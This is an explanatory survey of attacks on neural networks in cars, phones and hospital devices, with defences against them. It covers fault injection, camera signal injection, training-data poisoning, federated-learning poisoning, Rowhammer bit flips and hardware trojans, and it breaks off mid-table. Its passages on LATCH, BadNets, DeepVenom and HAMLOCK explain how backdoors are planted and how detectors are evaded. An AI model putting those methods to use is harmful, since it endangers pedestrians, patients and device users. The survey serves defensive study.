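Some faults persist after the disturbance ends. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, removed the casing from a commercial USB accelerator and aimed single electromagnetic pulses at it. At the most sensitive points, 18% to 31% of the pulses reduced the network's accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until someone reloaded the model. The stick kept returning answers in the normal format, without an error message.

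A pulse had the same effect when the stick was idle with a model already loaded, so the researchers conclude that checking a model only when it loads is not enough. The damage is probably in the loaded copy, since reloading the model repairs it. Other pulses caused small errors or made the stick hang. The researchers could not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

### LATCH, a backdoor that a fault triggers

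LATCH, an attack that Hommes and colleagues developed, lets the attacker choose the result. It combines a fault with a backdoor that someone planted in the model earlier, either by poisoning the training data or by editing the finished weights in the supply chain. The fault changes one number during the calculation, and it did not reduce the accuracy of a network without the backdoor.

The researchers first studied which changes a fault reliably causes on an ARM Cortex-M4. They found that they could set one byte in a feature map, the grid of activations that one layer passes to the next, to 127, the highest possible value. They then prepared networks that give a chosen class whenever that byte is very high. The camera's picture contains no trigger, so an investigator who examines it afterwards finds nothing unusual.

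The tests of LATCH used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The table shows how often an attempt produced the required fault.

| Target of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, input picture | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 100% |
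| Digits, one multiplication instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | not tested |
| Colour pictures, second layer | 5.8% | 100% |

The paper reports a backdoor success rate of 100% in all these tests, but that rate includes only the attempts in which the fault succeeded. With electromagnetic pulses, most attempts had no effect. When the fault success rate was 13%, the first success came after a median of six attempts. At 5.8%, an attacker would have about a 45% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

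How much a fault matters depends on how the device uses the model's results. If a car takes the majority result from many frames, a fault that works 13% of the time would not change the outcome, but one that works nearly every time would. If a lock opens after a single positive result, one false positive is enough to open it.

The researchers also made the attack easier by adding a signal to the program that marked the start and end of the target operation. A real attacker would have to work out the timing from the chip's power use or emissions, which Hommes and colleagues call more challenging but not infeasible.

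### Which detectors LATCH evaded

Hommes and colleagues tried four established methods of finding backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that makes the network assign pictures to one particular class. STRIP blends a picture with others and flags it if the network's prediction hardly varies. Activation Clustering looks for separate groups in the network's activations, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to test whether one of them controls the result.

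When the trigger was a pixel in the input picture, all four methods detected the backdoor in the digit network and three detected it in the colour-picture network. When the trigger was in the first layer, three methods detected it in the digit network and one in the colour-picture network. When the trigger was in the second layer, only Activation Clustering detected the backdoor in the digit network, and no method detected it in the colour-picture network. Most of these methods search for a pattern in the input, and LATCH doesn't leave one there.

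The researchers then adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its tests. This version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every clean picture, so it would be useless as a filter on a running device. The same method might still help to test a model before release, since one altered byte should not normally determine the output, but the tester would have to know which byte to alter and what value to give it.

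### Interference between camera and processor

An attacker can also corrupt the picture on its way from the camera, without interfering with the processor. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack, carried out at Ritsumeikan University in Japan. A device wired to the camera link overwrote a small square in the corner of each picture, covering less than 0.5% of the area. A traffic-sign network with a backdoor triggered by this square then classified other signs as a 120 km/h speed limit.

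The paper gives the attack's success rate as 83% in its abstract, 91% in its results and 92% in its conclusion. When the researchers instead printed the mark on the picture of the sign and photographed it, only 11% of attempts succeeded because the mark did not always appear in the same place, a problem that wiring solved. They suggest that an attacker could rent a shared car, connect the device and later trigger it by radio while someone else is driving.

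*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs neither a wire nor a backdoor. It exploits the way colour cameras send pictures, in which rows of blue and green pixels alternate with rows of green and red ones. If interference corrupts a row, the processor may discard it and move the next row up. From there on, it interprets green as red or blue, which produces a purple stripe that ends when the loss of another row restores the order.

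A single stripe disrupted most of the results. The researchers tested eight cameras and showed some of them pictures on a monitor. Four object detectors missed, invented or mislabelled at least one object in 82.7% to 98.5% of attacks. Two face detectors missed or invented a face in 80.4% and 76.3% of attacks. Making a detector miss one particular object worked in an ideal set-up, but outside it the attacker would need to see the camera's pictures and calculate the stripe in real time.

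The effect of interference also depends on the type of sensor. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), earlier researchers could inject patterns of their choice into CCD sensors, which are still common in science and industry. In CMOS sensors, which most consumer cameras use, interference has so far mainly produced stripes and noise. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) provides simulated traffic pictures with such distortions, which developers can use to make driving systems more robust.

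### A parked car, a stolen phone and a hospital device

| Experiment | Distance | Equipment | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | wired to the circuit board | glitch generator | the program and its pattern of power use |
| Kučerák and colleagues | just above the chip, casing removed | pulse generator and positioning stage | sensitive points on the chip |
| Hommes and colleagues | close to the chip, or wired for voltage glitches | pulse or glitch generator | the planted backdoor and an identical board to practise on |
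| Oyama and colleagues | wired to the camera link | signal generator built from a reconfigurable chip | the planted backdoor |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 cm, or 30 cm with a directional antenna | laboratory transmitter, or a home-made one for under $40 | the camera model |

None of these experiments attacked a complete self-driving car, a phone's face authentication or a medical device in use.

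Interfering with a parked car achieves little by itself, because a car that is switched off has no loaded model to damage and will load a fresh copy when it starts. The attacker therefore has to leave behind something that works while the car is moving. Jiang and colleagues showed that this is possible for a camera by fixing their cheap transmitter, less than 15 cm long, to the back of a dashboard camera in a vehicle. The camera's pictures then misled an object detector. They suggest an attacker could do this during a car wash or a repair. To attack the driving computer, the attacker would have to leave equipment right next to its chip.

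A thief with a stolen phone has plenty of time and can open the case. Camera interference is still an unpromising attack, because it hid faces far more often than it created them, and a phone that detects no face stays locked. Jiang and colleagues mention that an invented face could pass as an enrolled person, but give no success rate. Flipping a yes-or-no answer inside the processor would be more useful to a thief, but Lee and colleagues expect their method to be less effective on general-purpose processors than on the simple chip they tested. A limit on failed attempts would also help protect against faults that rarely succeed.

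Hospital devices often stay on between patients, and patients, visitors and maintenance staff may be able to get near them. The result on the idle accelerator suggests that one pulse could spoil every diagnosis until the next restart. Staff would probably notice a network that is almost always wrong. A fault that triggers a backdoor for one patient would be much harder to notice, but the attacker would first have to get the backdoor into the device.

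### Repeating the calculation

The most direct reply to a fault is to calculate twice and compare. If the attacker can cause the same fault both times, the results agree and the comparison is worthless, so Hommes and colleagues tested a version with random numbers. To multiply an input of 7 by a weight of 5, the processor might add 3 to the input and subtract the extra part afterwards:

(7 + 3) × 5 − 3 × 5 = 35

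It then repeats the calculation with another random number, such as 11, and should get 35 again. A fault in one calculation makes the two results differ.

The researchers protected the copying of the input picture in a similar way and attacked it 500 times. The check raised an alarm in 21.4% of attempts, and no fault got through. This protection assumes the attacker can cause only one fault at a time. Two faults in quick succession could defeat it, but the researchers' equipment was too slow to test this properly. In a simulation of the protected multiplication, they found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to get past the check.

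Protecting the multiplication also turns one instruction into ten. Since a network consists mostly of multiplications, the whole model would run about ten times more slowly, which might be acceptable in a small sensor but not in a car.

Repeating an inference does not reveal lasting damage, because the damaged copy of the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Kučerák and colleagues therefore also suggest test pictures with known answers, as Oesch and colleagues do. If one inference in 100 is a test, testing takes 1% of the computing time, but up to 99 wrong answers could go undetected between tests.

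### Sensors, shielding and authenticated pictures

Sensors in a chip can detect the disturbance itself instead of its effects. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) describes sensors that check whether the edges of the clock signal arrive within an acceptance window. With a wide window, the sensors could not distinguish eight of the twelve types of clock glitch from the small irregularities of a normal clock. A narrower window detects more glitches but probably causes more false alarms. The manufacturer has to build these sensors into the chip, so they cannot protect existing devices.

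Many cameras already contain a sensor for electromagnetic interference. Some of their pixels lie under a cover and measure what the camera records in complete darkness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, use these covered pixels to detect attacks, because interference raises their values too. If each altered row has a probability q of escaping notice, the probability that r rows all escape is about

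q^r

With q at 0.9, an attack that alters 50 rows would escape detection 0.5% of the time. In the best case, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were both 2.7%. If that rate applied to single frames, a camera taking 30 frames per second would produce almost 50 false alarms a minute, so a car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. The method requires no new hardware, but it cannot restore the picture after detecting interference.

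Shielding keeps some interference from reaching the cable. Jiang and colleagues call it the first and most effective step, but they found the shielding in commercial cameras weaker than expected. Zhang and colleagues warn that meeting the usual electromagnetic compatibility standards is not enough, because those standards deal with accidental interference. Better handling of lost rows would also help and would not require metal shielding.

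Oyama and colleagues propose authenticating the camera's pictures, much as a digital signature protects a medical scan. The camera would attach a code calculated with a secret key to each picture, so the processor could detect any change made on the cable. This would require extra circuits in the camera and a protected key. An attacker could still corrupt every frame, leaving the car without usable pictures. Authentication also does not protect against a fault in the processor after the check.

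### Monitoring the network's behaviour

A runtime monitor checks the network itself for unusual behaviour. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a small circuit that tracks eight numbers during each inference, including the average brightness of the input, the largest activation in one layer and the confidence of the answer. The circuit flags the inference if any number falls outside its normal range for the predicted class. Two flags in three successive inferences raise an alarm.

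The researchers flipped random bits in the weights of a small image network. Harmless changes caused hardly any extra flags. When the changes seriously reduced the accuracy of a network with 32-bit weights, TERMon flagged 88.1% of inferences on average and at least 66.5%. It also flagged 1.03% of inferences on the undamaged network. At 30 pictures per second, the two-in-three rule would then give a false alarm roughly every two minutes. Requiring four flags in six would reduce that to about one every 85 hours, if the flags are independent, but could delay a real alarm.

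The prototype used about 7% of the logic on a small reconfigurable chip and reached each decision in two clock cycles, although ordinary software still calculated the eight numbers. This approach uses far fewer resources than repeating every multiplication. It is suited to detecting lasting damage like that in the USB accelerator, provided that the manufacturer gives the monitor access to the network's activations.

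Sateesan and Dushku exclude faults in activations, registers, arithmetic and instruction order from their threat model, so they did not test TERMon against clock glitches or LATCH. TERMon's alarm rule is also poorly suited to detecting LATCH, because a fault in a single inference can produce at most one flag.

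## What does keeping training data in-house prevent?

The LATCH fault attack needed a network that already had a backdoor, and the most studied way to create one is to poison the training data. Keeping training data in-house makes poisoning much harder for outsiders, who can no longer simply submit pictures. It protects less against people who already have access to the data, and not at all against someone who corrupts the weights during training without changing the data.

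### How a few pictures teach a backdoor

Suppose an attacker copies some pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow square to each, labels the copies "speed limit" and puts them in the training set. When the developer starts training, the network at first answers "stop" for the copies, so the loss is large and the training program shifts the weights to make "speed limit" more likely. The many ordinary stop signs push the weights the other way. The copies differ from the ordinary signs only in the yellow square, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on both is to treat the square as evidence for "speed limit".

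A single weight shows why this hardly affects clean accuracy. Suppose that t is 1 when the square is present and 0 when it is absent, and that the weight w links t to the score for "speed limit":

score = a + wt

Here a is the contribution from the rest of the picture. The slope of the loss with respect to w is proportional to t, which is zero for every ordinary picture, so clean pictures never lower w, however many the developer has. If "stop" normally leads by 6 points and each poisoned picture raises w by 0.05, ten such pictures raise it by 0.5 in each pass through the data. After 13 passes w is 6.5, and the model answers "speed limit" whenever the square is present. Without the square, wt is zero and the answer is still "stop".

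In a real network the steps shrink as the loss falls, and the network also has to learn to recognise the square. *BadNets* reports signs of this learning in its traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in one of the later layers became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

### Traffic signs and spectacles in 2017

That network learned from a collection of 8,612 pictures and sorted American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

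| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | not applicable | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They did not report how many sign pictures they poisoned. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, the attack worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set.

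The average accuracy doesn't show that, with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who tested each class separately might have become suspicious. The attacker in this scenario also ran the training and could change its settings, and so had more power than someone who can only add training pictures.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only add pictures to the training data and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. They used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They poisoned the data by digitally adding the same glasses to pictures of various people and labelling all of them as one chosen person. After training with 57 poisoned pictures, or about one in 10,500, the network identified around 90% of test pictures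 with the glasses as that person. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

Unlike the printed frames that Sharif and colleagues designed for a particular wearer, these glasses could be an ordinary pair, and anyone who knew the secret could wear them. The attacker could also make the glasses almost transparent in the training pictures, so that anyone checking the data would hardly see them, and use a fully visible pair later. With purple sunglasses, 57 pictures were still enough for a success rate above 90%, while a thin black frame required about ten times as many.

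An attacker who wants the network to accept only one particular photograph of a face, and slight variations of it, needs even fewer pictures. Five poisoned copies gave a 100% success rate in all ten trials.

Real glasses worked less reliably than edited pictures. Five volunteers posed in real sunglasses, and the researchers tested each person on a network whose training pictures showed only the other four wearing them. With 40 poisoned pictures, the attack always worked for two volunteers, but for the other three it sometimes failed even with 200.

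### A backpack that hides a pedestrian

A detector has to locate objects as well as name them, so an attacker can teach it to overlook something. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, used a black backpack as the trigger. For 5% of the pedestrians in the training pictures, they pasted the backpack over part of the person and shrank the bounding box to a single point, which taught the detector that nobody was there.

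An average of 75.1% of pedestrians with the backpack then went undetected in the KITTI collection of street scenes, and 97.1% in a second collection, CityPersons. The attack also worked on iPhone photographs of people with a real backpack, taken at various distances, but failed when the person turned by 90 degrees.

The pasted-in backpack made some of these pedestrians harder to detect even without a backdoor. On KITTI, it lowered the score of a detector with no backdoor from 42.5 to 32.6 on a standard 100-point measure of detection quality. With the backdoor, the score fell much further, to 13.0. The attack was also easier to notice on one of the two detectors, because its score on clean KITTI pictures fell from 41.4 to 34.1.

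A common object is an inconspicuous trigger for a backdoor, but the attacker cannot control who carries it. If the trigger is a backpack, the car might overlook any pedestrian with a similar one, which would endanger strangers and could also lead the manufacturer to discover the problem.

### What in-house management consists of

Keeping data in-house could mean only storing it on the company's own server. To stop poisoning, the developer also has to control who adds or changes the data, and check what they add. The table lists six practices and the attack each one addresses.

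| Practice | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recording each picture's origin | pictures from unknown sources | poison from an approved source |
| Restricting access | changes by outsiders and most employees | changes by people whose job is to edit the data |
| Signing each dataset version | secret changes after signing | poison that was there before signing |
| Having two people label each picture | false labels from one dishonest labeller | two labellers who cooperate, or altered pictures with correct labels |
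| Screening for outliers | poisoned pictures that affect the network in an unusual way | poison that resembles normal variation |
| Logging training runs | unrecorded changes of data, settings or starting model | bit flips in the training computer's memory |

Several of these practices appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends recording changes in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and even a permanently cropped or resized picture should become a new entry with a note of what changed.

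Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, extend this record to training. They want developers to be able to trace every model back to its data and settings, and to keep earlier versions they can return to. If someone discovers 57 poisoned pictures two years later, such a record shows which models were trained on them and who added them. This makes the damage easier to limit and may deter an employee who expects to be identified, but it cannot prevent the first attack.

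A signature proves who approved a dataset and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the labels are right.

### How well screening finds poisoned data

The simplest way to screen training data is to look for unusual pictures. Chen and colleagues calculated the average of all their training pictures and removed the 5% that differed most from it. This removed none of the poisoned pictures, because a face in sunglasses is not unusual. Counting the pictures of each person did not help either, because the clean data already had far more pictures of some people than of others.

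Newer methods examine the activations that a picture produces inside a network. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, first train a network on the suspect data, even though it may learn the backdoor. They then take the activations h that a picture produces in one layer and try to reproduce them by mixing the activations hⱼ of trusted pictures from the same class:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

The shares αⱼ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the program chooses them to minimize the remainder r. Suppose two trusted stop-sign pictures give (4, 0) and (8, 0), and a suspect picture gives (6, 5). An equal mix of the trusted pictures gives (6, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 5). An unusual but clean picture also leaves a remainder, but its direction usually differs from those of other remainders. When many pictures in one class have remainders that point the same way, they probably share a trigger.

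Across twelve attacks and three collections of small pictures, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the network, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

At these rates, in a set of 50,000 pictures of which 500 are poisoned, SCR would miss two or three poisoned pictures and wrongly flag up to 990 clean ones. The developer would have to inspect the flagged pictures or discard up to about two clean ones for every poisoned one. SCR also needs a starting set of trusted pictures, 30 per class in these tests. For 1,283 people, somebody would have to verify the labels of 38,490 pictures.

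In most of the tests, 1% or 5% of the data was poisoned, which seems far more than Chen and colleagues needed. The share within the attacker's chosen class may be a better comparison, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study that includes chest X-rays, points out. If the class makes up a share q of the clean data and the poison makes up a share p, the poisoned share of the class is

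p / (q + p)

With ten equal classes and 1% poison, the poisoned share of the target class is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. In the face attack, with 57 poisoned pictures among 600,000, the share is about 10.9% if the target person has an average number of pictures. The poison is therefore more concentrated than "one in 10,500" suggests, and a method that examines each class separately may have a fair chance of finding it.

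Screening is much less dependable when the attacker leaves the labels correct. In these clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the chosen class, and may also blur or distort the features the network would otherwise rely on. In *RPP* (2026), five established detectors found 86% to 98% of the poisoned pictures from a BadNets attack but only 2% to 22% of those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Another detector, ASSET, found 92% of the Narcissus pictures but only 53% of those from a different attack, Sleeper Agent. SCR did well on four clean-label attacks, but Narcissus was not among them.

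*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concludes that established screening methods work well against a patch that the attacker reuses, but work poorly against triggers that differ from picture to picture. A developer doesn't know which attack to expect, so a detector's worst result matters more than its average. Using several detectors would help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

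### Insiders and contracted labellers

Chen and colleagues considered an insider the most likely attacker because companies often employ their own team to collect and label data. A member of that team could add a few dozen pictures during normal work. Access controls would not stop this person, and the new pictures would have a valid signature.

Having a second person label every picture stops a lone insider who can only choose labels, provided that someone investigates disagreements. It is less effective against insiders who cooperate. Suppose 20 people label 600,000 pictures, and a computer assigns each picture to two of them at random. There are 190 possible pairs, so two dishonest labellers would have about 3,160 pictures in common. That is far more than the 57 pictures in the face experiment, although they would still need pictures that contain a suitable trigger.

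Labelling is also the part of data management that companies are most likely to outsource. According to Li and colleagues, developers of driving systems typically pay outside firms to do it. Those firms' workers decide what the pictures show, even if the pictures never leave the developer's servers.

An outside labeller may be able to create a backdoor by changing labels alone, without editing any pictures. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers such backdoors. In one test, the attacker had relabelled trucks as deer. A detector that compares each label with those of similar pictures found 99.1% of the false labels, but about three quarters of the pictures it flagged were correctly labelled. Dogs and cats look more alike, and when the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats, a stricter setting of the same detector found only 38.8% of the false labels. A dishonest labeller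 would presumably choose classes that people already confuse, and could explain a discovered error as an honest mistake.

The developer can check the contractor's work by relabeling a random sample, but this is more likely to catch widespread carelessness than a few deliberate errors. If 57 of 600,000 labels are false, a sample of 6,000 has about a 44% chance of including at least one, and a single wrong label would probably not cause alarm.

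### Public data and pictures of public places

Many developers add public pictures to their own because they need more variety. The NSA and its partners warn that nobody can assume such collections are free of malicious content. They recommend checking a dataset before adding it, signing it on arrival and asking the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data. A supplier can honestly give that certificate without having noticed the poison. (A downloaded starting model raises a similar problem, since it may already contain a backdoor.)

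Pictures that the developer takes itself can also contain triggers. A company that drives its own cameras through a city can't control what people stick on the signs. If an attacker puts yellow squares on stop signs but the company labels the pictures correctly, the attack fails and may even help the company, because the network learns that a stop sign with a yellow square is still a stop sign.

The attacker could put the squares on speed limit signs instead, hoping the network learns to associate the two. This clean-label attack in the street would probably be difficult. The network can already recognise a speed limit sign from its shape and number, so relying on the square would do little to improve its predictions. Digital attacks get around this by distorting the other features, but that is harder to do unnoticed on a real sign. Even digital clean-label attacks often fail. When Yang and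 colleagues tried three of them on collections with 100 or more classes, none reached the 80% success rate they required.

Automatic labelling would make such an attack easier. If a company lets an existing network label new pictures, a sticker that fools this network also produces a false label. The company would then add the mislabelled pictures to its own training set, with a correct record of where they came from. The risk would be lower if people checked at least the signs that look damaged or altered.

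### Hospitals that train together

A single hospital may see only a few cases of a rare disease, so hospitals have a good reason to combine their scans. Once they do, each depends on the others' security. If each of ten hospitals has an independent 1% chance that someone poisons its data undetected, the chance of this happening at one or more of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Privacy can prevent hospitals from sharing scans at all. In federated learning, the scans stay where they are and the model travels instead. A coordinator sends the current weights θ to all n hospitals, each trains on its own scans and returns the resulting change Δ, and the coordinator adds the average:

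θ′ = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The process then repeats. Every hospital keeps its data in-house, so the coordinator cannot examine any of it. Wingarz and colleagues explain that this lets a participant poison its own data unseen or falsify the change it sends back. A participant can also exaggerate the change to offset the averaging. With ten hospitals, an attacker who wants to raise a weight by 0.5 sends a change of 5, and the average is 0.5 if the others leave that weight unchanged.

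In some research, a single compromised participant poisoned the shared model in one round of training. Other attacks need several rounds or many participants, and the model gradually recovers once the attack stops. A coordinator can reject unusually large changes, but attackers have got past even averaging methods designed to tolerate dishonest participants. Abbasi and colleagues describe how attackers can also avoid attention by having several participants each contribute only part of the backdoor.

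Better privacy can make such attacks harder to detect. The changes a hospital returns can reveal information about its patients, and in some cases researchers have reconstructed the training pictures from them pixel by pixel. Cryptographic methods can protect patients by combining the changes without showing the coordinator any individual one, but the coordinator then cannot inspect each change for anything suspicious. Hospitals that train together therefore still need to test the finished model, preferably on scans that none of them supplied.

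### A backdoor from clean data

Screening might find poisoned pictures and false labels in training data. In DeepVenom, Cai and colleagues instead used Rowhammer to flip bits in the weights of a clean model while the victim was fine-tuning it on clean data.

On his own computer, the attacker starts with the same public model the victim starts from. He fine-tunes five copies using about 5% of the victim's data, then looks for a trigger and a set of bit flips that together create the backdoor in all five. Flips that work on five slightly different copies are likely to work on the victim's copy, even though the attacker never sees its weights. He then runs a program on the victim's computer that causes these flips while the victim is fine-tuning the model.

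The flips survive because each training step adds a small change to a weight's current value, so training continues from the altered value. In the main tests, the victim's step size was 0.00002. If a flip raised a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and every later step were about that size, undoing the flip would take about 37,500 steps in the right direction, and the runs had only a few thousand left. Training on clean data can still weaken the backdoor by adjusting other weights, so the attacker repeats the attack in several rounds, most of which need only one or two more flips.

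| Network and task | Bit flips | Success with the trigger alone | Success with trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18, ten kinds of object | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, satellite pictures | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of object | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% |

On average, the success rate was 97.8% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In three of the five cases, the trigger alone worked about half the time, so the flips account for only part of the success there. The traffic-sign result is more convincing because the trigger did little without the flips.

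DeepVenom gets past both protections. Screening the data finds nothing because the data is unchanged, and read-only memory does not help because the backdoor is already in the weights when the developer releases the model.

However, the attacker has to know the starting model and run a program on the same machine as the training, though it needs no special rights. The machine's memory must also have weak cells in suitable places. When the attacker had only 1% of the victim's data instead of 5%, the success rate fell to 47.8% on one network and 40.2% on another. The success rate also depended on the victim's training settings, which the attacker does not control. In the worst case for the attacker, with a different training method and a larger step size, the house-number attack succeeded 58% of the time.

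The researchers carried out the real attack on ordinary processors, but developers mostly train on graphics processors. For graphics processors, the researchers only simulated the flips by changing the weights in software, with nearly the same success rates. GPUHammer has since shown that real flips in a graphics card's memory are possible.

Cai and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps every weight within its layer's original range. This reduced the attack's average success rate on two networks to 39.7%. When the attacker accounted for the limit and used about three times as many flips, the success rate rose back to about 92%.

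A simpler defence is to train on a computer that runs nobody else's programs. A developer that keeps the whole process in-house may already do this, but one that guards its data and then trains on a shared rented server does not. To stop DeepVenom, in-house management therefore has to cover the training computer as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues include restricted training environments in their framework for a similar reason.

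### The cost of less varied data

Refusing all outside data closes several of these routes, but it can make the network worse at its ordinary task. A company that tests its cars in one sunny region has few pictures of snow-covered signs. A hospital with one type of scanner has no scans from other types to train on. A lack of variety in the training data may also explain why Hu and colleagues' infrared face generator sometimes failed on a white volunteer.

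These errors can occur without an attacker and can affect every user. Suppose a diagnostic network is used on 100,000 patients a year, and training it on one hospital's scans raises its error rate from 5% to 6%. It would then give 1,000 more wrong results a year. A backdoor would harm only the patients on whom someone used it, if anyone ever did. For a screening programme, the more varied data could easily be the safer choice, even with a small risk of poisoning. It might not be for a face lock, where a single false acceptance may be all an attacker wants.

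Screening can also make the training data less varied. Yang and colleagues note that a clean picture may look suspicious only because the trusted pictures include nothing like it. A developer who deletes every flagged picture without checking it may remove rare cases that the network most needs to learn.

Developers can reduce this drawback by using outside data only for testing. Poisoned pictures in a test set may distort the measured accuracy, but they cannot create a backdoor if nobody trains on them. If the network does badly on snow-covered signs from another country, the developer knows to collect its own pictures of such signs.

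## What if the chip, the compiler or the starting model comes from outside?

A developer that collects every training picture itself and locks the finished model in read-only memory probably still buys the chip, uses someone else's compiler and starts from a downloaded model. Neither protection covers these products, and researchers have used each of the three to make a network give wrong answers that tests on the model alone did not reveal.

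### How a malicious circuit gets into a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, explain that the risk has grown because chip companies buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and often pay an outside factory to produce the chip. Any of these firms could add a trojan, and one that acts only rarely can pass the tests that manufacturers run on finished chips.

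An outsider could also alter the design files as they pass from one company to the next. Warnecke and colleagues note that a single dishonest participant is often enough.

### A trojan that swaps thirty weights

Companies usually design an accelerator chip before the network it will run exists, which makes it hard to build a backdoor for that network into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues (released in 2023, presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2024) therefore designed a trojan that does nothing until someone programs it. The attacker adds the circuit during design or manufacture, then later obtains a car with the chip, extracts its traffic-sign network, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the trojan. The loading could happen through a software update or during a visit to a workshop.

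Whenever the accelerator fetches weights from shared memory, the trojan compares their address with its list. If the address matches, the trojan replaces certain weights as they enter the accelerator's own buffer. The copies in storage and shared memory stay correct, so checking their hashes doesn't detect the change.

A trojan has little room to store weights, so the attacker wants to change as few as possible. The researchers looked for a change δ to the weights that minimises

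loss(stop sign, "stop") + loss(stop sign with trigger, "right of way") + λ‖δ‖

The last term penalises changes, and λ sets how heavily. When the researchers penalised only the number of changed weights, changing two was enough. But those two changes were so large that they widened the range of values and therefore the quantisation step size, which altered 43,739 stored weights. Penalising the total size of the changes worked better, since it required changing seven weights but left the others as they were.

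Quantisation weakened the backdoor, so the researchers swapped more weights when they tested the attack on a real accelerator, a commercial Xilinx design. With 30 weights swapped, the network classified 78.15% of stop signs bearing the trigger as "right of way". Swapping more weights raised this to at most about 83%. The trigger was large, covering 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised network without the trojan. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow inference. A developer who tested the car would therefore see a genuine model file, normal speed and normal accuracy.

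The attacker needed only 30 new photographs of stop signs and no training data. The researchers also prepared a backdoor for a face recognition network that identifies 2,622 people. Changing five weights gave a 90% success rate, but they did not run this backdoor on the accelerator.

The weakest assumption is that the attacker gets access twice, years apart, first to the chip's design and then to the finished car. The experiment also left out part of the second step. The researchers used a reconfigurable chip and loaded the new weights by rewriting its configuration, but an attacker with an ordinary chip would need a hidden way to program it. Warnecke and colleagues consider the whole attack realistic for states and multinational corporations.

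### HAMLOCK, a backdoor in two halves

HAMLOCK, an attack by Amgain and colleagues, requires access only once. The attacker is a company that makes a custom accelerator and receives the customer's network to fit it to the chip. The company alters the network so that one to three neurons react strongly to a trigger, and adds a small circuit that monitors those neurons and changes the result when they react.

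In the simplest version, the attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero everywhere except where the trigger will appear. The attacker then adjusts the remaining weights, or the trigger, to make their weighted sum as large as possible. The circuit reads only the sign bit of the neuron's output or its eight exponent bits, so it does not have to analyse the picture. For example, an output of 1.5 has an exponent of 127 in the 32-bit format, while an output of 40 has an exponent of 132, so a circuit with a threshold of 130 can tell them apart. When the output passes the threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

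Poisoning the training data could not replace this careful editing, because when the researchers tried it, they found no single neuron that clearly separated pictures with the trigger from clean ones.

A developer might inspect the neurons in the first layer, so a second version spreads the signal over three neurons in randomly chosen layers. The circuit acts only if all three pass their thresholds. If each neuron passed its threshold by accident on 1% of ordinary pictures, independently of the others, all three would pass on one picture in a million.

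With one neuron, the attack succeeded every time on handwritten digits, traffic signs, small pictures of objects and the larger ImageNet collection. With three, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, and about 97% on traffic signs. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by less than three percentage points. On ordinary hardware, the altered networks assigned the attacker's class to at most 0.6% of the pictures with the trigger.

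According to the paper's summary, the extra chip area and power can be "as low as 0.01%". The share depends heavily on which accelerator the attacker adds the circuit to. In this table, the lower figure is for one neuron and the higher figure is for three.

| Accelerator designed for | Extra area | Extra power |
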